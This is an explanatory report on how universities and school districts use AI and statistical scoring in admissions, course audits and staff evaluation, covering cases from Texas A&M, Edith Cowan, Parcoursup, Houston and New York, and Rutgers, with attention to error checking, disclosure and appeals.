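The critics had noticed the system after its creators gave a talk at the University of Maryland. They argued that it preserved the committee's old biases, for example by undervaluing women's colleges and historically Black universities. The creators replied that the model gave no weight to gender or ethnicity when they included these as inputs. This is weak evidence of fairness because, as with the dropout scores, other inputs such as the applicant's previous university can carry much of the same information.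 Comparing scores across groups would have been more informative, but Manish Raghavan, who researches bias in algorithms, was surprised to find no sign that anyone had done so.

Steve Rolston, chair of Maryland's physics department, also doubted that one human reviewer was much of a safeguard. He said that telling a reviewer the algorithm would reject someone "will inevitably bias the way you look at" the file. The largest disagreements in 2013 give some reason to worry, because they involved files for which the procedure required only a quick check. The model scored these applicants between 1 and 2, while reviewers scored them between 2 and 4. The committee still often rejected them, as the model had predicted.

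### Edith Cowan University: sending uncertain cases to staff

Edith Cowan University in Western Australia, which receives about 70,000 applications a year, may eventually process some of them without human review. Its AI system, which iTnews reported on in October 2026, compares the application form, uploaded documents and existing records with the course's entry requirements. It then makes a recommendation, shows how the evidence relates to the requirements, and sends uncertain or complex cases to an experienced assessor.

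Peter Corbett, the director of student administration, said the university was "reasonably confident we don't need a human-in-the-loop every time". He would like the system to make offers automatically, though the university has set no timeline. INTO, a company that recruits international students for universities, already advertises "zero-touch" offers within 15 minutes for the UK.

Automation is easier to defend here than at Texas, because whether an applicant meets a published requirement is often a question of fact. However, sending only uncertain cases to staff assumes that the system can identify the cases it might get wrong. The table uses invented error rates to show what happens when it can't.

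| | System is confident | System is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Applications an assessor sees | 0 | 10,000 |
| Errors left if assessors correct all they see | 1,200 | 0 |

In this example, 1,200 applicants get the wrong result even though the system is ten times more accurate when it is confident and the assessors never make a mistake. These errors would not appear in the university's records, which would show assessors overriding 2,000 recommendations, all from the uncertain group. A manager might conclude that the system was good at identifying its own errors.

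Confident errors are also likely to cluster. If the system misreads an overseas qualification as below the entry requirement, it may do so with high confidence for every applicant who holds it. Lowering the threshold for review would send more cases to assessors, but might still leave out these applicants because their confidence scores are so high.

To find such errors, assessors need to do blind checks on some of the confident cases. A random sample of 600 would contain about 12 errors, enough to estimate that the system was wrong in roughly 1% to 3% of confident cases. It would be much less likely to expose a problem with one qualification, because if 200 applicants held the misread qualification, a 1% sample would include only about two. The university should therefore sample unusual qualifications more heavily and, when it finds an error, search for every similar case.

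It also matters whether the system can refuse people automatically. Corbett spoke only of automatic offers. If an assessor reviewed every proposed refusal, an error the system made with high confidence would exclude a qualified applicant only if the assessor missed it too. The system could still make wrong offers, and a student who lacks the background for a course may pay fees and then fail. A university has less incentive to look for wrong offers, since admissions bring in revenue.

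Student Select's software, which predicts admissions decisions for universities, has a similar weakness. The company's chief technology officer told Higher Ed Dive that the software sorts applicants into three tiers and that staff can approve the top tier more quickly. Staff are then least likely to look carefully for mistakes in an applicant's favour. Stoyanovich said admissions staff need enough background to decide whether to accept or contest a recommendation. At Edith Cowan, the explanations may help assessors decide, provided they have time to check them against the original documents.

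### Why applicants rarely know enough to appeal

A student with a low mark can usually see her work and any comments on it, but a rejected applicant often gets only the decision. The applicant may not know that AI was involved, what it recommended or whether anyone disagreed with it. Even if she knew her score, she might need to know how the university treated other applicants to tell whether her rejection was fair.

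Some universities have said little about these systems. Few people had heard of Texas's system when it ended, although its creators had published a paper about it seven years earlier. At Chapel Hill, The Daily Tar Heel had to obtain documents to confirm how long the university had scored essays automatically. Student Select cited contract terms when it declined to name its clients. Virginia Tech announced its system before using it, but its vice provost, Juan Espinoza, told Fortune that other colleges were interested but wary of a backlash. A university that doesn't disclose its system may avoid both a backlash and most appeals.

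### Parcoursup and the duty to publish selection criteria

France requires its universities to disclose more. Students apply for undergraduate courses through a national platform, Parcoursup. A commission at the institution reviews the applications for each course and may use an algorithm to help. French administrative law normally requires public bodies to disclose the rules of algorithms they use in decisions about individuals. A 2018 law exempted these commissions to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Refused applicants could instead ask for the commission's criteria and methods, and the academic reasons for its decision.

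The student union UNEF challenged this exemption. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law on the condition that, once the national admissions process is over, each institution publishes the criteria it used and states in a report to what extent it used algorithms. The Council accepted that secrecy protects the independence of the academics who assess applications. It also reasoned that no decision could rest on an algorithm alone, because the commission and then the head of the institution had to assess the applications. But it held that keeping all information about the criteria from outsiders would go too far.

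The ruling did not require institutions to publish the algorithms themselves. UNEF (2020), in *Parcoursup*, claimed that it did, but according to a ministry answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, commissions may still withhold them. Courses publish more than 11,000 reports a year, according to the same answer.

The same published criteria can produce different rankings, depending on how they are weighted. Suppose a course reports that it considers school marks first and a motivation letter second. Applicant A has 16 out of 20 for marks and 10 for the letter, while applicant B has 14 and 15. If marks count for 60%, B wins by 14.4 to 13.6. If they count for 90%, A wins by 15.4 to 14.1. Both formulas fit the published description, so an outsider could not tell which one the commission had used. The Council says a refused applicant, however, can learn how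 the institution weighted its general criteria. This might let her notice that the commission had ignored a qualification or misread a mark. She could then challenge the refusal in an administrative court. She could also go to court if the institution refused to give her the documents.

Teachers, unions and researchers can use the public reports to compare courses and ask why one relies on an algorithm more than another, even if they have no case of their own. The European right to an explanation, by contrast, belongs to the person affected. The reports come too late for that year's applicants, but the next year's applicants can use them.

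They also put some pressure on the academics on the commissions, who have to account for how much of the ranking an algorithm produced. A February 2020 report, quoted in a question to the Assemblée nationale, described the rankings as "increasingly automated" and called for courses to publish their local algorithms. The ministry maintains in another answer to the Assemblée nationale that teachers make the offers, not an algorithm. Both descriptions could be accurate if a commission looks at every file and then mostly keeps the algorithm's order. A report would be more useful if it also stated how many applicants the commission had moved up or down.

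## AI review of course content in Texas public universities

In 2025, the Texas A&M University System, which runs 12 public universities, began using AI to search its lecturers' syllabuses. It did not disclose the search terms, whereas French universities have to publish the criteria they use to rank applicants. A lecturer whose course comes up in a search cannot override the result and has to persuade an administrator that the course is acceptable.

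### The recorded lesson and the new policy

In September 2025, a state legislator published a video of a student objecting to a lesson on gender identity at Texas A&M University in College Station, the flagship of the Texas A&M University System. The university fired the lecturer, Melissa McCoul, the next day. According to the AAUP's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the system's regents, the university's president also removed a dean and the head of the English department from their posts. The president resigned ten days after the video appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the system's chancellor, Glenn Hegar, ordered an audit of courses at all 12 universities in the system.

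In November the governor-appointed Board of Regents adopted a policy on teaching about race and gender, which it tightened in December. No course may advocate "race or gender ideology, or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity". Guidance issued in January 2026 also banned teaching these subjects in core courses, which count towards general education requirements. Other courses may teach them only if the university's president agrees in writing that there is a "necessary educational purpose". A second policy forbids lecturers from teaching material inconsistent with the approved syllabus.

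Academic staff had little formal power to resist. According to PEN America, a free-expression group, a state law that took effect on 1 September 2025 left faculty senates with only an advisory role, which weakened shared governance just before the audits began.

### One question about feminism, several answers

The Texas Tribune obtained internal emails about the audit. Staff used an OpenAI service, through an existing subscription, to search syllabuses and course descriptions for words that could raise concerns under the new policies. Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, told colleagues to prepare for about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester. James Hallmark, the vice chancellor for academic affairs, told the regents that "AI-assisted tools" would examine courses under "consistent, evidence-based criteria".

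On 25 September, Castillo had asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism, and got a different number each time she reworded the question. She told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or staff needed to fine-tune their requests. Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not eliminate. Chris Bryan, a spokesman for the university system, later said that staff were testing whether the results were accurate and repeatable, and that "people, not software" would make any decisions. The system went on to use AI to screen courses under the new policy, Hallmark said in January 2026 (WTAW, *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President*, 2026).

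Some variation is reasonable. A plain word search for "feminism" returns the same list every time, but a language model's list depends on what it counts as discussing feminism. A careful human reader would also give different answers to "Which courses discuss feminism?" and "Which courses teach feminist theory?" The differing numbers don't show which, if any, was right. To find out, someone would have to do blind checks on a sample of the syllabuses.

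Officials said the audit would ensure that students knew what they were signing up for. This is a legitimate aim, and AI could help by comparing each syllabus with the course description. But a search for sensitive topics doesn't show whether the two match. A course called Feminist Theory that teaches feminist theory would come up in the search even though it matches its description.

### How a lecturer could challenge an unstable result

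A lecturer who wants to check a flag would need different information under each of Castillo's two explanations. If the result depends on the wording, the lecturer needs the exact query. If the tool also adapts to earlier queries, the lecturer needs those too, because the same question could give a different answer the next day. The lecturer is unlikely to get either. Castillo told staff that she would share search terms in person or by phone rather than by email, and officials did not give the Tribune the list of terms they planned to use.

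Trying several wordings can also increase the number of false flags. Suppose 5,000 courses do not discuss feminism, and each version of the question wrongly flags 2% of them. One search gives 100 false flags. If staff try ten versions and keep every course flagged at least once, they could have about 900, assuming the errors are unrelated. Real errors would overlap more, so the total would be lower, but it could still grow with each search. An official who disliked a course could keep rewording the question until the course appeared. Chris Gilliard, of the Critical Internet Studies Institute, told the Tribune that users can often goad these systems into giving the answer they want.

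A lecturer could use this instability in her defence. She could ask for the query, the date, the document searched and the passage that led to the flag. She could also ask staff to reword the query several ways and run each version on her course and similar ones. If her course is flagged under one wording but not five others, the flag is weak evidence, and administrators should explain why they singled her out.

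The argument that the search was unreliable works better against a decision to investigate a course than against a decision made after someone has read the syllabus. If the syllabus plainly assigns a feminist text, the argument helps the lecturer little, because she and her dean can both read it there.

She may then need to argue about how she teaches the text. T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, told the Tribune that finding a topic in a syllabus "tells you nothing about how it's talked about". A lecturer might assign a political manifesto so that students can criticize it. How a text is taught matters a great deal under a ban on advocacy, but a syllabus often doesn't mention it.

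University staff could have raised these problems early. Martin Peterson, a philosophy professor at College Station who studies the ethics of technology, said that nobody had asked academic staff, including members of the university's AI council, about the tool. He generally opposed the audit but was "a little more open" to using a tool of this kind, provided the university researched it first.

### Texas State's advice to rewrite descriptions with AI

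In October 2025, administrators at Texas State University, which is not part of the Texas A&M system, flagged 280 courses. They gave lecturers until 10 December to remove wording the university did not consider neutral from course titles, descriptions and learning outcomes, and the university suggested using AI for the editing. It would not tell the Tribune how it had chosen the courses, so it is unclear whether AI flagged any of them.

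Administrators urged lecturers to drop words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and gave them a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant. The prompt instructs the chatbot to identify language that signals advocacy or ideological commitments and write three alternatives without it. It doesn't include the option of leaving the description unchanged, so a lecturer who uses it will probably get three rewrites even if none is needed.

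Lecturers could reject the chatbot's suggestions, but they still had to revise the course or risk losing its place in the spring schedule. Aimee Villarreal, president of the AAUP's Texas State chapter, said this created pressure to comply, which may have pushed some lecturers towards the AI assistant. She also said that academics usually lead curriculum changes and take longer over them. PEN America reports that staff saw no sign of a process for appealing the administration's decisions on course content.

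A more neutral description can also be less accurate. Officials suggested renaming courses with titles like "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to something like "Race and Public Health in America". If the course teaches future nurses how to reduce racism in hospitals, students can learn less from the new title about what the course covers. A lecturer who uses the AI assistant should therefore compare each rewrite with what she plans to teach.

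### How administrators cancelled Leonard Bright's course

Leonard Bright, who leads the AAUP's College Station chapter, had taught a graduate seminar called Ethics in Public Policy for seven years. *A Public Texas University Censored My Classroom* (Bright and Rodriguez, 2026) describes it as the only ethics class of its kind open to graduate students. The AAUP's complaint gives the fullest account of what happened to the seminar, told from the professors' side.

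On 9 January 2026, Bright's head of department told him that reviewers had flagged the course as needing an exemption. When he asked why, she pointed to "some of the readings" for week 5 without saying which. Bright replied that he would not advocate any position and so did not need an exemption. Four days later, on the second day of the semester, his dean told him that a vice provost had given a different reason. The readings were acceptable if Bright said he would not advocate a position, but his syllabus mentioned "sexual orientation" in a statement on academic freedom, which also assured students that they need not agree with him. He had to drop the topic or list every time it would come up.

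Bright said he couldn't predict this in a discussion-based seminar. He also worried that he would break the second policy if a student raised the topic on an unlisted day. The dean cancelled the course on 14 January. According to PEN America, the dean told staff and students that Bright had "declined" to say when he would cover these issues. Bright says he told the dean that the issues were integral to the whole course.

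Either a keyword search or a person skimming Bright's syllabus could have picked out "sexual orientation", and the AAUP doesn't say which did. It also describes no stage at which someone outside the administration reconsidered the decision. Bright could exchange emails with the people applying the policy, but that falls well short of an appeal.

Landon Sadler, an English lecturer, got further through the exemption process. His department head and dean approved his syllabus for a course on LGBTQ literature, but the president refused the exemption because the justification was not compelling enough. Sadler could not resubmit. The university then cancelled the whole course, including a section belonging to Vanita Reddy, a professor on leave who had not yet submitted a syllabus. According to FIRE's *Texas A&M University*, administrators told Peterson to remove excerpts from Plato and other material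 from his introductory philosophy course or teach a different course.

The clearest link to AI is at Tarleton State University, another member of the system. In December 2025, the head of historian Aaron George's department told staff to upload their syllabuses to Simple Syllabus, which the complaint describes as AI-powered. Words such as "diverse", "bias", "gender" and "climate" would receive "extra scrutiny". A list like this could flag a course on weather because it mentions climate. George heard nothing more and assumed that his courses had passed. In January, administrators told him that he would lose one course unless he removed two readings, *The Gay Manifesto* and Kevin Kruse's *White Flight*. They did not object to an essay by Phyllis Schlafly against equal rights for women.

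Later that month, after a student complained about another of George's courses, he received an email telling him that he had violated the policy, but not how. He guessed at the violation, deleted a reference to "LGBT Americans" from a passage about the Fourteenth Amendment, and got the course approved. Anyone can submit such a complaint anonymously through the system's online portal, so switching off the AI would not stop the flags.

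Bryan's assurance that people would make the decisions gave lecturers limited protection. Department heads and deans could reject a weak AI flag, but they had just seen colleagues lose their posts over one lesson, so they risked more by approving a doubtful course than by asking for changes.

### How many courses the universities changed or cancelled

The College Station figures below come from the AAUP's complaint, and the Texas State figure comes from the Tribune.

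| Review | Outcome | Courses | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Station, spring 2026 | Syllabus reviewed | About 5,400 | University staff, with AI's share undisclosed |
| | Syllabus changed | Hundreds | Lecturers, to comply with the policy |
| | Sent to the president and provost | 54 | Deans |
| | Exception granted | 48 | President |
| | Cancelled | 6 | Administrators |
| College Station, Arts and Sciences, autumn 2026 | Changes required | 7 | College administrators |
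| | Cancelled | 3 | College administrators |
| Texas State, October 2025 | Flagged for revision | 280 | Administrators, by an undisclosed method |

These figures don't include the number of courses AI flagged, so nobody outside the universities can work out how often staff overrode the tool.

According to WTAW, interim president Tommy Williams said College Station reviewed its syllabuses over the holiday break. Reviewing 5,400 syllabuses at ten minutes each would take 900 hours, or about 53 hours for each of the university's 17 colleges and schools. Staff could have done this, so the speed of the review doesn't prove that software did most of the reading.

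The president granted 48 of the 54 requested exceptions (89%), but this doesn't show that the review was lenient, because deans had sent him only 1% of the syllabuses, after lecturers had already changed hundreds. The six cancelled courses may not be the six that did not receive exceptions, because Bright's dean cancelled his course over missing details.

Some lecturers cut material before anyone objected to it. One AAUP member removed a foundational book because he feared the university would cancel his course. A log of flags and overrides would not record these changes. Publishing the search terms might reduce guesswork about what will be flagged, but it would also show lecturers which words to avoid.

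### The lawsuit of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, the AAUP and four professors, Bright, Reddy, Sadler and George, sued the regents in a federal court in Houston. They argue that the policy violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by favouring some views over others. For example, they say that a lecturer may teach that sex and gender are the same but not that they may differ. They also call the policy too vague for lecturers to know what it forbids. They want the judge to block the policy, restore the cancelled courses and withdraw the orders to remove readings.

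The regents defend the policy as simple. WTOP News' *Professors sue Texas A&M System over limits on teaching race, gender* (2026) quotes one of them, Sam Torn, as saying they were making sure lecturers teach "what the course syllabus specifies". He also said the board had left university presidents to determine the difference between teaching and advocacy. This makes it harder to argue that every campus will apply the same rule.

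The lawsuit challenges the policy and how universities apply it through syllabus reviews, but not the use of AI. The complaint mentions AI only in George's account of Simple Syllabus. The plaintiffs do not ask the judge to stop the searches or make the system disclose its search terms. If they win, the universities could still use the same software to search for other subjects.

Castillo's results could have supported the claim that the policy is too vague. Officials gave several definitions of "advocate" in a few months, and if they can't settle what the word means, they cannot tell which version of a query is correct. But the plaintiffs would probably need to show that an AI result affected a particular course, which is difficult while the universities do not disclose the AI's flags. Houston schoolteachers who brought a due process claim over secret performance scores could show a link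 more easily, because each score was about a named teacher.

A recent decision supports the professors. Mondaq's *Faculty Bring Federal Challenge To Texas A&M System Policy Restricting Viewpoints* notes that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had just upheld an order blocking similar restrictions on university teaching in Florida. The Houston judge does not have to follow that decision because Texas is in a different circuit.

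The case was still undecided in late October. Brill (2026), in *Union Fights To Preserve Challenge To Texas A&M 'Woke' Ban*, reports that the AAUP was urging the judge to preserve its First Amendment claims. The AAUP expected departments to start reviewing spring 2027 courses as early as October, so lecturers may have to rewrite another set of syllabuses before the court rules.

The regents could also change the policy. FOX 7 Austin's *Former Texas State professor fired over socialism conference speech shares renewed hope* reports that a dismissed historian hopes Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa will appoint regents who take Texas State in a new direction. At Texas A&M, regents serve six-year terms, and going by the appointment dates in the complaint, only three of the nine terms end in 2027. Unless others leave early, new appointees could not form a majority until 2029.

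## Teachers who challenged their own scores: Houston and New York

Schoolteachers in Houston and New York went to court over their individual scores, whereas most of the Texas lecturers could not find out whether software had flagged their courses. The teachers' scores came from statistical models of pupils' test results rather than from language models, but the cases are still useful to university staff because they show how judges respond when educators challenge scores for their own work.

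### How value-added scoring works

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' test results. The model predicts each pupil's result from how other pupils with similar past results did. The teacher's score is the average difference between the actual and predicted results. Suppose a teacher has five pupils, and someone entering the data misreads pupil C's 77 as 71.

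| Pupil | Predicted | Actual | Difference | Difference with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 61 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 70 | 68 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 75 | 77 | +2 | −4 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 89 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 0 | −1.2 |

An error of *e* points in one of *n* results changes the score by *e*/*n*, so the same error in a class of 30 would lower the teacher's score by only 0.2 points.

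Houston then divided each score by its standard error, a measure of how far the score might be off by chance, and sorted the results into five ratings. A result from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average, −2 up to −1 meant "below", and less than −2 meant "well below". With the misread digit, the five differences in the table have a standard deviation of 1.92, so a simple standard error is 1.92/√5, or 0.86. The teacher's result is −1.2/0.86, or about −1.4, so that one digit moves her rating from "no detectable difference" to "below".

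Mistakes in the records of children outside her class can also change her score, because the prediction of 75 for pupil C comes from those children's results. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, reports that a contractor's miscalculation gave the wrong rating to 44 of the 440 Washington, D.C., teachers with such scores. Half of the wrong ratings were too low and half too high. The district had fired one teacher because of the error and was trying to reinstate them.

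Even a correctly calculated score is imprecise. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) reports that most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that value-added scores have large standard errors even with several years of data. The scores do contain some information. In a few studies that randomly assigned teachers to classes, a teacher's earlier score correlated with her new pupils' gains, though generally at less than 0.5. The association recommended that anyone publishing the scores report their precision and limitations. SAS, which calculated Houston's scores, said in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that its models largely followed the association's recommendations.

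### Why Houston's teachers could not reproduce their scores

The Houston school district used SAS's scores to appraise teachers from 2011 to 2015, and for part of that time pupils' performance made up half of the appraisal. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether it met this goal. The local teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected three of the teachers' claims but allowed one to continue.

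Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. They did not receive the equations, the computer code or the full set of test results used in the calculation. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which admitted that it had never checked or audited the scores. The district also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores.

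Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley and one of the teachers' two expert witnesses, had much better access but could not reproduce the scores either. VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* reports that, after months of negotiation, SAS let him view the code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. (The blog's author, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, was the other expert witness.) Rothstein said that the district had supplied far too little information, and that each score depended on every other pupil in the district, and sometimes in the state. Even if the code had been published, a teacher would therefore also have needed thousands of other children's test records, which a district has good reason not to hand out.

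The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's reports. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy. He was more concerned that one teacher's wrong score could alter all the others, because no teacher could then verify her own score without the data behind everyone's.

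### Why one claim survived and three failed

The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, which applies when a public body takes away something people are entitled to, such as a secure job. A Texas teacher facing dismissal is entitled to know the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied on an earlier case in which the government had fired two air traffic controllers over drug tests and their urine samples were later destroyed. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but the appeal court overturned their dismissals because they could not get their own tests of the samples. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a drug test looks for a physical substance by a widely accepted method, while experts disagree about how to measure effective teaching.

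The district argued that a score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it. Smith did not believe an officer would feel free to do so when the district itself used the scores to decide which teachers were ineffective. He looked at how much the score influenced decisions in practice, which the EDPS also recommends checking when staff nominally have the final say.

The district also argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that trade secrets did not entitle the district to violate the teachers' rights. If a public body cannot explain a secret score well enough for a fair hearing, it has to stop using the score for that purpose, and the company can keep its secrets. *Litigating Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2018), which draws on a presentation by the teachers' lead lawyer, says that SAS's secrecy gave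 the lawyers an opening for their procedural claim. If SAS had let Rothstein check the calculations fully, the teachers might have lost their best argument.

The teachers' broader criticisms of the scores failed. They argued that the scores were too unreliable and biased to be a rational way to judge them. But the Constitution requires only a rational link between a policy and a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Smith accepted that governments may use "blunt tools". He also held that the system was not too vague, because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and broadly how the district measured it.

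The third failed claim was that the district made supervisors adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to match the test-based scores. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith held that even if it did, the policy would not be the kind of unequal treatment the Constitution forbids. It would still be a serious flaw, because a supervisor's rating can expose a wrong score only if she forms it independently. If she adjusted her rating to match a wrong score, it would seem to confirm the mistake.

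The case was settled without a trial. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the American Federation of Teachers, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. The district also agreed to set up a panel of district and teacher representatives to make recommendations on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, notes that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it. As described, the promise covers only dismissals, and the district could still base those on scores from a supplier willing to disclose its calculations.

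In a later Houston dispute, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the works for state's teacher evaluation system*, the union sued in 2023 over new evaluation criteria, arguing that the district had broken state law by not gathering teachers' input. The day after the union filed, a county judge temporarily stopped the district from using the system. A union can win on that argument without access to an algorithm and before any teacher has a score.

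### Lederman v. King: from 14 to 1 in a year

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, on Long Island. In 2012–13 her growth score, New York's version of a value-added score, was 14 out of 20, which counted as "effective". The next year it was 1, which counted as "ineffective", the lowest rating. The share of her pupils meeting the state standard had risen slightly in mathematics, to 72%, and fallen in English from 69% to 61%, compared with a state average of 31%. She could not appeal within the system, so she sued under Article 78, the procedure Newby later used against Adelphi.

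The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils did well, but 26 out of 32 had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. (The percentages fit a class of 18, so the 32 probably counts English and mathematics results separately.) The distinction is fair, but growth is hard to show near the top of a test. One of her pupils had scored 394 in mathematics the year before, and the model predicted 399. The pupil answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, for a score of 377. Lederman received 27 out of 100 for that pupil's growth.

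Seven experts supported her, including Rothstein and Amrein-Beardsley. They argued that small classes made the scores less reliable, that no published research supported scores based on a single year of tests, and that the model could be biased against teachers of very strong or very weak pupils. Aaron Pallas of Columbia University pointed out that the state rated 7% of teachers ineffective every year, even if every class in New York improved. The state's expert compared her with 100 teachers whose pupils were most similar to hers and found that 80 were rated effective and three ineffective. This suggests the model did not automatically fail teachers with classes like hers, though it doesn't explain why her score had fallen so far.

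In *Matter of Lederman v King*, McDonough (2016) had to decide whether Lederman's score was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the state had acted "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts". Lederman had the burden of proof, and McDonough found that she had met it. He cited the evidence of bias, her small class of strong pupils, their limited room to show growth, the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1 and, "most tellingly", the fixed percentages. He cancelled the score and the rating.

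He did not rule against growth scores in general. He considered her wider challenge moot because the state had by then barred their use in employment decisions until after 2018–19 and created an appeal procedure. He also refused to unseal confidential data. *Rating Teachers by Students' Test Scores is "Arbitrary and Capricious"* (Teachers College, Columbia University, 2016) quotes Pallas as saying that the arguments would apply to "a great many teachers". The criticism of fixed percentages applies to everyone the state rated, but few teachers could point to a fall from 14 to 1. Lederman's score had returned to the "effective" range in 2014–15, well before she won in May 2016.

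Houston's teachers had criticised the quality of their scores in much the same way, but lost on that point because the constitutional test was so lenient. Teachers elsewhere mostly lost too. *Moving Forward While Looking Back* (Paige, 2020) lists twelve reported decisions on value-added scores. Teachers succeeded on a claim in only three, one of which was mainly about the loss of tenure.

### What a challenger needs

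To check her own score, a lecturer needs the data behind it, a way to recompute it, and the method, including any thresholds. A list of the students counted, with their results, might be enough to find a simple mistake, such as counting a student who left her course in the second week. With five students and a published formula, she could recompute the score by hand. If the calculation depends on other people's records, the university could let an expert of her choice run it under a confidentiality agreement. A university should negotiate this access before it signs a contract, because the supplier has little reason to agree afterwards.

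Recomputing a score is harder if a language model produced it. The model's marks can vary between runs, as they did in the Qatar trial, so a different result would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. The university would need to keep the exact input, the model version and the output, and run the model several times.

A recalculation that matches the original score shows only that the university followed its own method. Smith distinguished between whether a score was calculated correctly and whether it measured good teaching. Lederman could show that her score made little sense, so she did not have to find an error in the arithmetic. But she needed both a sharp contrast between two years' scores and extensive expert help, which most lecturers would struggle to obtain.

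She also needed someone with the power to change the result. Her principal and superintendent called her pupils' results evidence of "extraordinarily effective teaching", but this did not change the score. Paige describes a similar limit in Washington, D.C. An appeal court held there in 2013 that an arbitrator could not rescind a teacher's final rating, though a complaint that the district had not followed its evaluation procedures could go ahead. A university that allows appeals against a score should let the panel correct the score and any rating or pay decision based on it.

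### Which university staff could use these rulings

The reasoning in the Houston case applies most directly to tenured staff at public universities. The District Court took its minimum standards for a fair dismissal partly from a case about the University of Texas at El Paso. Those standards include a hearing within a reasonable time, before a panel that has some academic expertise and appears impartial. However, the Houston decision is a trial court ruling in a case that settled, so courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

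Staff without tenure have less protection. A fixed-term contract creates a protected interest in the job only until the term ends. A public university lecturer dismissed midway through a one-year contract could therefore ask for the evidence behind her score, but she might have no constitutional claim if the university chose not to renew the contract. Penalties smaller than dismissal may not support a constitutional claim either. In a Tennessee case that Paige reviews, teachers lost bonuses because of their evaluations, and the court held that they had no protected right to a bonus or a particular evaluation. But Lederman could challenge her rating under New York law even though the state said it had not affected her job or pay.

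Constitutional due process does not bind private universities, so their staff have to rely on employment contracts, the university's own rules and state law, such as New York's Article 78. A union agreement can help staff at both public and private universities, for example by limiting what data managers may use to evaluate them.

Even staff with permanent contracts may leave before anyone examines the evidence against them. The Houston union identified twelve such members whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted another post without a dismissal hearing.

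## Union agreements at Rutgers and California State University

The Houston and New York teachers could challenge a score only after they had received it, and they could not fully see how it was calculated. A union can seek conditions before the employer starts using a system. Conditions written into a contract cover everyone the union represents, and nobody has to prove that a particular score is wrong. If a contract bars AI from tenure decisions, for example, a lecturer only has to show that the committee used it.

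A contract also gives staff a way to enforce its terms. At California State University (CSU), the agreement that ran until June 2025 had a grievance procedure ending in binding arbitration, according to the faculty union, the California Faculty Association. If CSU changes working conditions without negotiating, the union can also file an unfair-practice charge with the state's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB). An employee acting alone may not have that option. PERB's *July 2026 Board Decisions Summary* (2026) describes a University of California employee who complained that her employer had changed the rules on education leave. The board upheld the dismissal of her case, partly because she lacked standing to bring that claim.

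### The Rutgers dispute over Academic Analytics

In 2013, Rutgers signed a four-year, $492,500 contract with Academic Analytics, a company that compares academics' output. According to the New Brunswick Faculty Council's *Report and Resolution on Use of Academic Analytics*, the company counted each tenure-track academic's books, articles, citations, federal grants and awards, and combined the counts into a productivity index. Most academics could not see their own figures, even though a weighted index is much simpler than a language model and should be easier to check.

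The council surveyed staff in early 2016. Of the 490 who answered a question about errors, 415 had never seen their data, and 69 of the other 75 thought the data had at least some errors. Those 75 may not be typical, because department chairs and deans already had access and most academics did not. But by design, the index left out book chapters and state or private funding, and credited a federal grant only to its lead investigator. One respondent said it also missed key publications and treated editing a book as equal to writing one.

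Richard Edwards, the chancellor of the New Brunswick campus, acknowledged gaps in the data but argued that they affected other universities too, so comparisons between similar programmes were still useful. That is true only if the missing work is equally common in each programme. If two history departments each published 100 works a year, including 20 chapters in one and 50 in the other, an index that omitted chapters would count 80 works for the first and 50 for the second. Comparisons between colleagues in the same department could also be misleading. The council reported that academics who wrote for the university's agricultural extension service scored well below their colleagues because the database left out those publications.

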